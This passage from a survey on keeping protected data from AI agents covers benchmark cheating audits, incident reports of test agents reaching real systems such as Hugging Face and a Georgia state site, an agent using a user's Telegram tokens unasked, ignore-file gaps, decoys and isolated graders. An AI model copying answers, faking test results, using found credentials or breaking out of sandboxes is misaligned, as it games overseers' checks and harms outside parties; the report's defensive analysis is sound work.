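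These failures call for different repairs. If an agent finds a second copy of the answer, removal was incomplete. If an agent forges a library, it may never have seen the answer, so removal may have worked while the grading failed. With network access open, 25 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own code base. Dan and colleagues report that their restrictions prevented all such downloads. Repairing the environment can therefore sometimes be enough to protect held-out data, because the defender has a definite set of copies to remove. The claim that such repairs can never be enough is more convincing for cheating in general, because nobody can list every shortcut in advance.

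Training requires people to define what the model should avoid. CAISI found that its own prompts did not prohibit agents from looking up Cybench answers, while a rule in another test was so broad that it prohibited legitimate research. Clearer rules would help a model that tries to comply, but METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one task. o3 could recognise the problem, since it answered no all ten times METR asked whether one of its plans followed the user's intention.

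The low rates for the newest models suggest that training or other changes can greatly improve a model's behaviour. But a model with no violations on 96 tasks could still have a true rate of about 3%, and good behaviour cannot be enforced any more than a stated boundary can. METR also warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the environment and fixing those instead of punishing the model. This is the better use of an audit for held-out data, because removing a leaked answer also keeps it from later models.

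## Reports from deployed systems

An agent connected to the internet, a developer's computer or a company's shared files can reach other people's data, so it can do more harm than one that spoils a benchmark score by copying an answer. The public evidence about such connected agents consists mostly of case reports from AI companies, journalists, software vendors and users.

### Tests that reached outside systems

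In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, leaving them only a service for installing software packages. That service did not keep its users' activity separate, and about 1,200 agents communicated through it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had impossible tasks and looked for evaluation material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold such material, so they did not need a reference to it. They also got past network controls through a previously unknown flaw in the package service, so the case is not only about hiding data.

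Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in security exercises where Claude was supposed to attack only simulated targets. An outside partner had built the exercises, which relied on a closed network to keep Claude away from real systems. Anthropic believed the network was closed, but it was connected to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Testing whether the network was closed could have revealed the mistake.

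In these exercises, Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. This may have made it more likely to access a real company's server, since an agent told that everything around it is simulated has less reason to leave that server alone.

Anthropic later looked for similar problems in its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that no model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. Models used several configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The usual weakness in Anthropic's cases was how people had set up the barrier. OpenAI's case shows that the barrier itself can also have a flaw.

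### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder cases. Some involved websites run by federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
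- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.
- It used outside web services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages.

Only the third category is directly about protected data. The fourth is relevant because the limits were part of Anthropic's own harness, so there was a check outside the model, but it did not cover every route to a page. The form was open to any visitor, so hiding or restricting data would not have stopped the agent from submitting it. Preventing the submission would have required a check on what the agent sends.

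Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. For the same reason, it limited the detail it gave about each case.

More is known about one case that appears to belong to the third category. *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) collects the statements that Anthropic gave to Axios and the Guardian. Claude was gathering public data for an internal statistics project. The state of Georgia charges a fee for some of its aggregate vote counts, and the fee was the only barrier to them. An old version of the state agency's website still issued access tokens to visitors, and Claude requested one without being asked to. According to Anthropic, Claude did not reach the voter registration system or any individual voter's record.

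The harm was small, since anyone could have bought the same figures. But this is the closest of Anthropic's published cases to a failure of hiding, because the fee protected the data only from visitors who did not know about the old site. If the site had checked for payment when it issued the token, neither Claude nor anyone else could have got the data without paying.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is effective, but few customers could do the same with an agent they bought to work on the web.

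### Ignore files in coding assistants

Developers who want to hide a file from a coding assistant usually start with an ignore file. Vendors are fairly open about the limits of these files. The table compares the ones that Docker and Cursor provide.

| Route to an ignored file | Docker's `.agentsignore` | Cursor's `.cursorignore` |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file reader | Refused | Blocked |
| Built-in text search | Skips the file | Blocked according to Cursor, but a user found a gap |
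| Shell commands | Not covered | Not covered according to Cursor |
| Other tools | Not covered if they open files themselves | Not covered for MCP tools |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting outside tools to an agent. These tools run as separate programs, so the editor's file checks do not apply to them.

Docker's own file tools block both reads and writes to listed files. They resolve each path to the file it leads to before checking the list, so writing the path differently does not bypass the check. Docker also derives permission rules from the list for its other tools. Those rules check only the text that the model wrote, and Docker warns that they can miss a file whose path is written another way.

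Docker's file tools also hide the ignore file itself, which is sensible because it lists the secret files and an agent could use it to find them. But an agent with a shell can read the ignore file as easily as the secrets.

Cursor ignores some files by default, including the git directory and `.env` files, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. This default would not have prevented most of the copying from git history that auditors found in benchmark runs, because coding agents usually read that history through shell commands.

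In *Controlling LLM Context Exposure in Cursor*, a post on Cursor's user forum, a company with very strict data rules describes files that the model must never read. The company had relied on the ignore file to exclude them, but during ordinary work the agent wrote shell commands that read them anyway, sometimes because it was following up a tool's output or inspecting a file that seemed relevant. No attacker was involved, and no check covered the shell.

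A reply in another thread, *Security/Privacy issue*, calls this a known limitation. It recommends that users approve each terminal command individually and not let file-reading commands run automatically. This adds a check, but only if users keep reading the requests before they approve them.

An ignore file's coverage can also differ from its documentation. *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool* reports one user's test of a single version of Cursor from February 2026. The ignore file affected shell commands inconsistently, and the built-in search tool could still read ignored files, which is almost the reverse of what Cursor documents. Cursor may have changed this behaviour since, but a team that depends on an ignore file should add a harmless marked file to the list and try to read it with every tool after each update.

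### Passwords and keys in project files

An agent that finds a hidden password can use it, and the service it opens will usually accept the agent as the password's owner. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, makes this point about companies that give an agent its own account with narrow permissions. The agent can do more than those permissions allow if it can also read keys in settings files, in logs or in a developer's open sessions. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but the argument does not depend on its products. OpenAI found that agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on outside services during the Hugging Face incident.

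A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, describes a smaller case in *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*. The user kept access tokens for bots on the messaging service Telegram in a local `.env` file. The agent read the file, printed the tokens in the terminal, used them to make real requests to Telegram and tried to send messages to several chats. The user had asked for none of this. Judging by the scripts it created, the agent was testing the bots before a release. The tokens were separated from the agent only because its task did not require the file. Nothing outside the model stopped it from reading the file or using the tokens.

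The obvious fix is to keep the real tokens off the machine where the agent works and give it test tokens that reach only a test chat. The agent can then still check its work, which it could not do if the defender only blocked the file.

Harnesses can also make new copies of a secret. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports a study by the security firm Apiiro. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the harness saves the approved command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project. The file is meant to stay on the developer's machine, but some developers publish it with their code. Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in git histories, shared settings files and saved agent conversations.

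In these cases the agent did not have to search for the secret. The developer had supplied it for a legitimate command, and the tool saved it where the developer was unlikely to look. Secrets should have been removed from the command before it was saved, or at least checked for before publication. Any later agent that reads the project's settings can find the secret until someone deletes the copy and replaces the password.

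### Files that staff could always open

Offices have relied on a similar kind of hiding for much longer. Suppose a payroll manager saves a salary spreadsheet on a shared drive, such as one in Microsoft SharePoint. The whole company can open the folder it is in, but the folder has an uninformative name and is deep in another department's area. For years nobody outside payroll opens it, and the manager starts to think of the spreadsheet as private.

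The company then introduces an assistant that can search everything its user has permission to read. An employee asks whether their pay is typical for their job. The assistant searches the drive, finds the spreadsheet by its contents and answers with colleagues' salaries. It has broken no rule, and the access check has worked as configured. The salaries had been private only because employees did not know where the file was. The company should have restricted the file to the payroll department.

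People often call this problem *oversharing*. The permissions were too broad before the assistant was deployed, and a patient employee could have found the same file. But finding it now takes less effort. A person has to guess which folder to open, while a search index can cover the text of every file at once, so a dull name or an obscure folder no longer offers much protection.

Excluding the folder from the assistant's search is quick and may be a reasonable first step for the company, but it only hides the files, just as `.gitignore` only hides files from Docker's agent. Anyone with a link to the spreadsheet could still read it, and so could an assistant that opens links. Correcting the permissions takes longer, because somebody has to decide who needs each folder, but the corrected permissions apply to every person and program that respects them.

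McDaniel notes that American security bodies define insider threats broadly enough to cover such accidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition includes harm that insiders cause unintentionally with authorised access. A company that has dealt with careless employees therefore already has most of the relevant controls, but may have put off applying them to old folders because nobody seemed to be looking there.

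### Why incident counts do not give rates

Case reports are good evidence that a failure can happen and of the route it took. They are poor evidence of how often it happens. Suppose agents complete N runs, a share p of the runs end in a failure, someone notices a share d of the failures, and a share c of those become public. The expected number of public reports is

N × p × d × c.

Ten reports from a million runs could equally mean that one run in 100,000 fails and every failure becomes public, or that one run in 1,000 fails and only 1% of failures become public.

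Anthropic's searches show that incidents can go unnoticed. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security tests and found three of its four incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which Anthropic discovered only while preparing material for METR. These contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further incident as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful rate, because the search deliberately included many kinds of runs in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible.

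People can also notice an event without recognising its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity on June 27, before the attack on Hugging Face, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The public might never have heard about the warning if nothing worse had followed.

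A failure that harms an outsider is more likely to become known, since the outsider can report it. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did. When an agent reads a forgotten password file on its own user's computer, usually no outsider is affected, and the user may not notice. Public reports therefore probably underrepresent these ordinary failures relative to dramatic break-ins. They also leave out cases where hiding worked, because people don't report files that an agent didn't find.

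Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI gave METR's team more than a thousand transcripts and invited them back twice to fill gaps, but it set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR says that the text discloses any redaction important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its team relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

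OpenAI's first statement described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions. METR, which had independent access, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. This changes what a defender has to protect, since removing the answers but leaving the scoring code within reach would not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

Calculating an incident rate requires counting every run, including the uneventful ones. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released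 models were off, so the figure does not apply to an office assistant or a coding agent. OpenAI had also turned off its deployment safeguards before the Hugging Face incident, and it maintains in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the attack.

Defenders can act on some of these reports without knowing how often the behavior occurs. One documented case is reason enough to move a password out of a project folder, because moving it takes little effort. Cutting an agent off from the web is harder to justify from a single case, because it also prevents much of the agent's legitimate work.

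## Experiments with concealment and decoys

Concealing data may still help a defender who cannot remove it or restrict access to it, and several experiments from 2026 measured how much. Most used agents instructed to find security flaws or break into a website, so they tested concealment against deliberate searches rather than ordinary work that happens to lead to the data.

People often conflate different claims about hiding data. Let R(t) be the probability that an agent has read the protected data after a search of length t, measured in steps, minutes or money. Concealment *delays* the agent if it lowers R(t) for searches as long as the defender expects. It *isolates* the data only if R(t) stays at zero for every t, even when the agent knows where the data is and how the defender concealed it. A decoy can *detect* an agent by raising an alarm when the agent uses it, though this can leave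 R(t) unchanged. A decoy can also *divert* the agent by absorbing effort that would have gone into finding the real data.

### Obfuscated and encrypted code

Obfuscation rewrites a program to make it harder to understand without changing what it does. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared its effect on people and language models. They had seven small models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, read functions of fewer than 15 lines and predict their output. In an earlier study, 50 computer-science students had done the same tasks.

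The students' accuracy fell from 40% on the original code to 31% on code with meaningless names and a scrambled order of execution. The best model's accuracy fell from 64% to 56%, and was lowest, at 52%, when the names were misleading instead of meaningless. Five of the seven models scored below 16% even on the original code, so their results provide little evidence about obfuscation.

The researchers conclude that obfuscation still creates a meaningful barrier for current models. That may be true of models that, like those tested, have to work out the answer from the prompt alone. Some prompts also capped the answer at 50 tokens, and the better models' accuracy collapsed under tight limits. But an agent with a shell can run the function and read the output, much as the researchers ran obfuscated programs to confirm that these behaved like the originals.

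A study of encryption has the same limitation. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) used 12 methods to hide an internet address in each of 336 JavaScript programs, then asked five models to find it. Four of the models found it essentially every time when it was in Base64, or when the names in the program were changed, useless code was added or the structure was rearranged. When the address was encrypted, all five failed almost completely, although the key and the decryption routine were in the same file.

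The strength of the encryption made no difference. Models failed on XOR, a simple operation that combines each byte with a byte of the key, as they did on AES-256, a modern standard. This suggests that they could not carry out the calculation in their heads, so to speak, and that the cipher itself was not the obstacle. (The paper's discussion mentions a 100% success rate for Grok-2 on encrypted addresses, but Grok-2 reported finding an address in only 35% of all its queries, so that figure must be a mistake.)

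Morales and colleagues sent each program to the model in a single prompt and describe no tools. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, were also old. When the key is next to the data, decryption takes one function call. The researchers made that call to check that each routine returned the right address, and agents can make it too. The agent in *CHASE* (2026), a system for analysing malicious Python packages, has tools for decoding Base64, decrypting a common format and running Python in a sandbox. Morales and colleagues did not test encryption with the key out of the agent's reach.

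### Security flaws hidden from agents that can run code

The best evidence for concealment comes from agents that had tools. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) built AntiAgent, which rewrites a program before release so that agents overlook its security flaws, even if the developer doesn't know where they are. To find effective rewrites, the researchers had a model repeatedly alter programs with known flaws, ran an agent on each version, and kept the changes that made the agent miss or misreport the flaw. They turned these changes into 111 reusable rules.

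One of the test programs, ua-parser-js, identifies a visitor's browser and device. It matches the device name against a pattern without first limiting the name's length, so a very long name can make the program extremely slow. In the original program, Codex traced the name to the pattern, tested a long name and reported the flaw. The rewritten version removes some characters from the name and later puts them back, and it ignores the result of a check it runs. Codex concluded that this version had cleaned the name and reported nothing.

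The full test used 40 real applications, averaging about 37,000 lines, each with one known flaw. All the flaws became public after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised them. The agents could run code in a sandbox but not search the web, and had up to 60 minutes per program.

| Agent | Flaws found in original programs | Flaws found after rewriting | Average audit, before and after | Increase in cost |
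|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 62.5% | 30.0% | 3.0 and 3.2 minutes | 1.2 times |
| Claude Code (Opus 5.5) | 100% | 45.0% | 2.4 and 4.9 minutes | 2.4 times |
| ZCode (GLM-5.3) | 70.0% | 27.5% | 9.4 and 8.7 minutes | 2.0 times |
| OpenAnt (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 87.5% | 35.0% | 6.2 and 7.3 minutes | 2.7 times |

The rewritten programs passed all 10,062 of their own tests, and all 40 flaws could still be exploited, so the flaws the agents missed were still present. Rewriting also led the agents to report more flaws that did not exist, which an attacker would have to spend time checking.

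Another count in the study overstates AntiAgent's effect. Tian and colleagues compared three methods of rewriting code, including AntiAgent. Of the 40 flaws in the programs, Codex missed 30 under at least one method, and 28 of those under AntiAgent. But it had already missed 15 in the unprotected programs, so AntiAgent reduced the number it found by 13, from 25 to 12.

The agents generally stopped long before the time limit. AntiAgent worked mostly by leading them to conclude that there was nothing to find. The study does not show whether making them continue, or pooling the reports from several runs, would have uncovered more.

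The effect also shrank when Codex was told about it. Codex found 15 flaws instead of 12 when warned that the code might have been altered. It found 17, recovering five of the 13 flaws, when given a description of the kinds of changes and code with the comments and unused parts already removed. Kerckhoffs's rule assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works, so a defender who follows it should count only on the remaining eight staying hidden.

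Even those eight depend on Tian and colleagues' assumption that the attacker has no copy of the original program. One old commit in a git history would break that assumption. Ordinary updates may also weaken the concealment. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that a single kind of natural-looking rewrite can substantially lower agents' success, but also that success varies widely between neighbouring versions of the same software with the same flaw.

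A security flaw is probably easier to hide than a file, because an agent has to infer a flaw from the way many lines of code work together but can recognise a list of test answers as soon as it opens the file. A defender who gives a file an odd path or a dull name should therefore expect worse results than AntiAgent's.

### Honeytokens and canaries

A decoy can protect something it does not resemble, as long as it attracts the agent's attention. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) proposes adding harmless code that looks flawed, because agents can identify a possible flaw with little effort but need much more to confirm it. This diversion delays the agent, but the real flaw stays where it was, and as Tian and colleagues point out, an agent with a large enough budget still reaches it.

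Decoys more often serve as alarms. A *honeypot* is a fake system that attracts intruders, and a *honeytoken* is fake data with the same purpose. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Lance Spitzner with formalising honeytokens and distinguishing four kinds: user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest applied the idea to stolen password databases with "honeywords", which are false passwords stored among the real ones. Anyone who cracks the database and logs in with a honeyword alerts the server.

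A *canary* is a honeytoken with a unique value, so any copy of it can be traced to its source. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends canaries for agent benchmarks. The designer puts random values in places where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's output, the agent has reached something off limits and its score cannot be trusted.

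A canary's absence from an agent's output proves much less than its presence, because the agent may have read the real answers and missed the canary, or read the canary without repeating it. Detection is also more useful to a benchmark's owner, who can discard the run, than to a hospital whose patient records an agent has already read.

A canary works best when combined with a barrier that keeps the real data out of the agent's reach. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype in which the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, while the model's context contains only fake ones. If a fake credential appears in the agent's output, a monitor can raise an alarm, and the real one has not been exposed.

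### Optional Traps

Most tests of decoys compare them only with no defence, which makes it hard to tell whether the deception helped or whether any repair would have worked as well. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) added a comparison with a repair. It used a mock web service holding invented records, with a debugging page that leaked the key needed to export them.

In an exploratory first test, Ghifiardi left the leak open and put decoys beside it, including a backup file with a fake key. In both sessions with decoys, an agent running a 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored them all, took the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests. Two sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why a decoy next to an open route may do nothing, since an agent that already has what it needs has no reason to explore.

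The main experiment therefore put the decoy where the leak had been. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters attempted the export 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Runs that exported real records | Runs in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
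| Hardened, with a canary | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak stopped all the exports, and the canary, a fake key, added detection. When an agent tried to use the fake key, the service refused its requests for the next 15 minutes. The experiment could not have shown whether the canary also prevents exports, because there were none left to prevent. A canary might still help on a system with a second, undiscovered leak, provided that the agent tries the fake key before it uses that leak.

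The zeros come from short runs in which each agent had eight requests and 90 seconds, and the task told it which pages to use. Even for runs like these, Ghifiardi calculates that 0 successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

In a later test with several agents at once, a legitimate client set off the alarm. It had the correct key in its prompt but opened the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. Decoys traditionally rely on legitimate users having no reason to touch them, which isn't true of an agent that tries whatever looks useful. For a defender worried about goal pressure, the alarm was arguably correct, since the agent had used a credential nobody gave it, but the defender would be wrong to infer an attack. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse.

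The alarm also came late, because a canary that is triggered by use cannot stop an agent from reading data before then. In another of these tests, three attacking agents lost access as soon as they used the fake key, which was 39 to 59 seconds after they had received it.

### The Gingerbread House

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, combined decoys with a separate copy of the website under attack. Before each test, a model read the site's source code, listed the parts most likely to be attacked and designed fake pages and honeytokens. A router between the attacker and the site passed requests to the real site until it detected a confirming signal, such as the use of a honeytoken, a visit to a fake page or an attack on one of the listed parts. It then sent every new request from that client to the copy, which had its own network and a fake secret.

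The control group attacked the same sites with no defence. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model running in ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions. Researchers had developed the defence using the first 40 tasks and observations of Opus 4.8's behaviour, so they also built 20 new tasks.

| Attacker and tasks | Real site compromised, no defence | Real site compromised, with the defence | Only the copy compromised, with the defence |
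|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 development tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 defended tasks had no valid run, so the first zero is really 0 out of 31.

Roh and colleagues graded the copy as well as the real site, so they could tell whether the defence stopped attacks or diverted them. They found that it mostly diverted them. ARTEX's ability to break in was largely intact, and it often found a working attack. The real site was safe because the router, which the agent did not control, sent the attack to the copy.

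The decoys' contribution is less clear, because no group received ordinary blocking instead of deception. In 28 of ARTEX's 51 valid runs against this defence, the signal that confirmed the attacker was an attack on a part of the site that the planning model had listed, which a conventional filter might also have caught. Fake pages and other decoys supplied the signal in the other 23. They were useful when the model had failed to list the vulnerable part, but returning an error to every confirmed attacker might have protected the site equally well, a possibility Roh and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

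The results also depended on how quickly the router identified ARTEX. This typically took five or six requests, within half a minute, and until then ARTEX was interacting with the real site. In one Opus 4.8 run, the real secret leaked before the router reacted. The experiment did not test an attacker who switches to a new identity, which the router would treat as an unknown client.

An honest agent would get past this defence more easily than ARTEX did. If private records are open to anyone who requests the right page, an agent can get them without sending anything that resembles an attack. Nothing would trigger the router unless the agent happened to touch a decoy first.

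Two related systems leave the real target reachable and rely on the agent preferring the bait. In *AgentSnare* (2026), four attacking models scored between 38% and 59% on a measure of delay, and none exploited any of the 15 real flaws. *AgentTrap* (2026) was much less effective at prevention, reducing successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%, according to Roh and colleagues. How well diversion works seems to depend heavily on the bait and the attacker. Warning agents about decoys may also make it less effective. Roh and colleagues cite *Rouxii* (2026), which gave attacking agents advice on recognising honeypots, as evidence that prompting can make agents good at spotting them.

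### When concealment would count as isolation

These results justify using concealment to delay an agent, and decoys to detect or divert it, in addition to a boundary enforced outside the model. An experiment showing that concealment isolates data would have to give the agent working tools, the data's location and a full description of the concealment, and then let it search without a time limit. The AntiAgent study came closest to this by describing its rules to Codex, which promptly found more flaws.

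Even if an agent fails in all of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is roughly 3/n, so getting that limit below 1% takes about 300 runs. The limit applies only to the model, tools and search length tested. A claim about every possible search needs an argument about the mechanism, as with noninterference.

One test of isolation is whether an agent can read the data when given its path. A file that is merely hidden would fail this test. If the agent still could not read the data, something other than its ignorance of the location would be protecting the data, such as permissions that block the read or a decryption key the agent cannot access.

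For decoys to isolate the real data, it must be unreachable before the alarm as well as after it. The Gingerbread House router gives every new client access to the real site and withdraws it when something looks wrong. A router that started every client on the copy and opened the real site only after a login would meet this condition, but the login would then be protecting the data. The decoys would still be useful as an alarm.

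## Tests of keeping protected data outside the agent's environment

A grading program needs the answers to a task, so somebody stores them where the agent works or where its code will later run. Benchmark developers have tried four fixes for this problem, and a good way to compare them is to ask whether an agent that had the path to the data could read it. The comparison assumes that the agent knows the whole design of each fix, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. This assumption is realistic because developers often publish their benchmarks and models may have trained on them.

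The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, saw agents take fixes from the git history and from GitHub while working on SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS's setup code now moves the git directory to a hidden path in the same container and starts a new history with one commit. The test script restores the original directory for grading. CAIS has published the hidden path, so an agent that knew this design would know where to look. CAIS mentions no permissions that would stop the agent from reading the directory, so, as described, the history is only hidden. CAIS does not report that any agent found it, but warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive.

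Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench, includes *Reward Kit*, a package for writing grading programs. In October 2026 its developers proposed an addition called the Rewardkit Worker, which uses file permissions to protect the expected answers. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Worker runs the agent's submitted code under an account with few rights. The answers are in the same container, but the account lacks permission to read them, so even code that contains their exact location gets an error when it tries to open them. This access control depends on correct permissions and a sound operating system. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to become root on the machine that ran their container. File permissions do not stop root, and such a flaw would defeat container-based fixes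 too.

Cursor's strict harness, which produced the score drops described earlier, deletes the git history before the run and restores it for scoring. Even an agent that knows this cannot find the history during the run. The protection is less certain during scoring, because the tests run the agent's code after the history is restored. In principle, that code could look for the history and use it. Jain reports no such attempt and does not say whether scoring happens in a separate container. The CAIS setup has the same gap.

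SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues presented in November 2026, never puts the expected answers in an environment that runs the agent or its code.

| Fix | Where the answers are | If the agent knows the whole design |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden path (CAIS) | In the agent's container | It can read them unless permissions prevent it |
| File permissions (Rewardkit Worker) | In the container that runs its code | Its code gets an error if the permissions are right |
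| Deletion and restoration (Cursor) | Absent during the run, back for scoring | It finds nothing during the run, but its code might during scoring |
| Never entering (SplitBench) | With a separate grading program | Neither the agent nor its code has anything to find |

### Sealing an environment

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents 20 consecutive programming requests taken from a real project's past, so the project's later history contained the developers' solution to every request. Because git can keep old versions on disk even after its own clean-up command has run, they built a new git database containing only the history up to the starting point, instead of deleting the later history from the old one. They also removed other branches, logs, caches and stray copies of the later code, and corrected installed package files that named the future version.

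Deleting too much can break a project because some projects derive their version number from git tags, which label particular versions. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a milder policy that keeps the older tags and a stricter one that removes all tags.

Checks that protected data is isolated also need to run outside the agent's environment. Cuadron and Gupta had a model repair 167 environments in which the developers' own solutions had failed the tests, and accepted each repair if those solutions then passed. This check ran inside the repaired environments. A later audit found that the model had faked the expected test results in some repairs, and that some images contained the names of hidden tests. The researchers dropped all 32 flagged environments and moved the grader to a separate container, which receives only the agent's git directory.

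*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each common protection achieves alone by working out which of 419 episodes of cheating, spread over 178 tasks, it would have made impossible. Running the grader in a separate environment would have closed the routes in 82–95% of the affected tasks for four types of weakness, including access to hidden data. Most of the benefit for hidden data came from keeping the grader's files out of the container until scoring, because most of those leaks were files left within the agent's reach. Running the agent under an account with few rights would have closed about half of the hidden-data routes.

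Blocking the network closed only 2% of the routes, because nearly all the recorded cheating was local. In Cursor's audit, however, agents copied mostly from the web, probably because their tasks were old bugs with public fixes. A defender therefore has to find out where the copies are before choosing a protection. The percentages may be too high, because Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents, and an agent that found one route closed might have tried another.

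### BenchJack and shared environments

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways of cheating on a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark grades its tasks, then checks for eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, using only information and actions available to a model in a normal run. The resulting score shows whether the exploit works.

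Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Some exploits read answers that came with the benchmark, while others took control of the grading. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a patch could add a file that the test program loads automatically, which changes every result to a pass.

The researchers then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. Only four patches reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment or even a process.

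On the four benchmarks where repair worked well, up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. WebArena's main flaws had included leaked answers, which a patch can remove. But SWE-bench Pro was also among the four, and Wang and colleagues had listed poor isolation as one of its main flaws, so a shared environment cannot fully explain the difference between benchmarks. All these figures measure what a determined attacker can exploit, so they are much higher than the rates expected from agents doing ordinary work.

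A separate container is also not enough if the grader decides the result where the agent's code runs. In May, Harbor (2026) introduced an optional separate container for grading, to which it copies only the files that a task declares. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Houlamy and colleagues start from the same separation and then repeatedly attack and repair the grader. Even so, they report that the strongest attacker able to read the hardened grading code succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks.

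### How SplitBench works

SplitBench separates running the tests from judging the results. One of its tasks is to extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". In the original benchmark, one test file contains both the expression and the expected value, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench handles the task in five steps:

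1. The agent edits the ABS interpreter in its own environment, which contains no expected answers. It can try out any expressions it likes.
2. After the agent stops, SplitBench copies the project files that the agent changed. These files are called the *candidate*. Test files, build caches and running programs stay behind.
3. SplitBench adds the candidate to a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the modified interpreter.
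4. For each test case, SplitBench starts a new evaluation environment without network access. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on the test expressions and reports the resulting values.
5. SplitBench checks the size and format of the report and passes it to the *Oracle*, a grading program outside both environments. The Oracle compares the values with the expected answers and decides whether the candidate passes.

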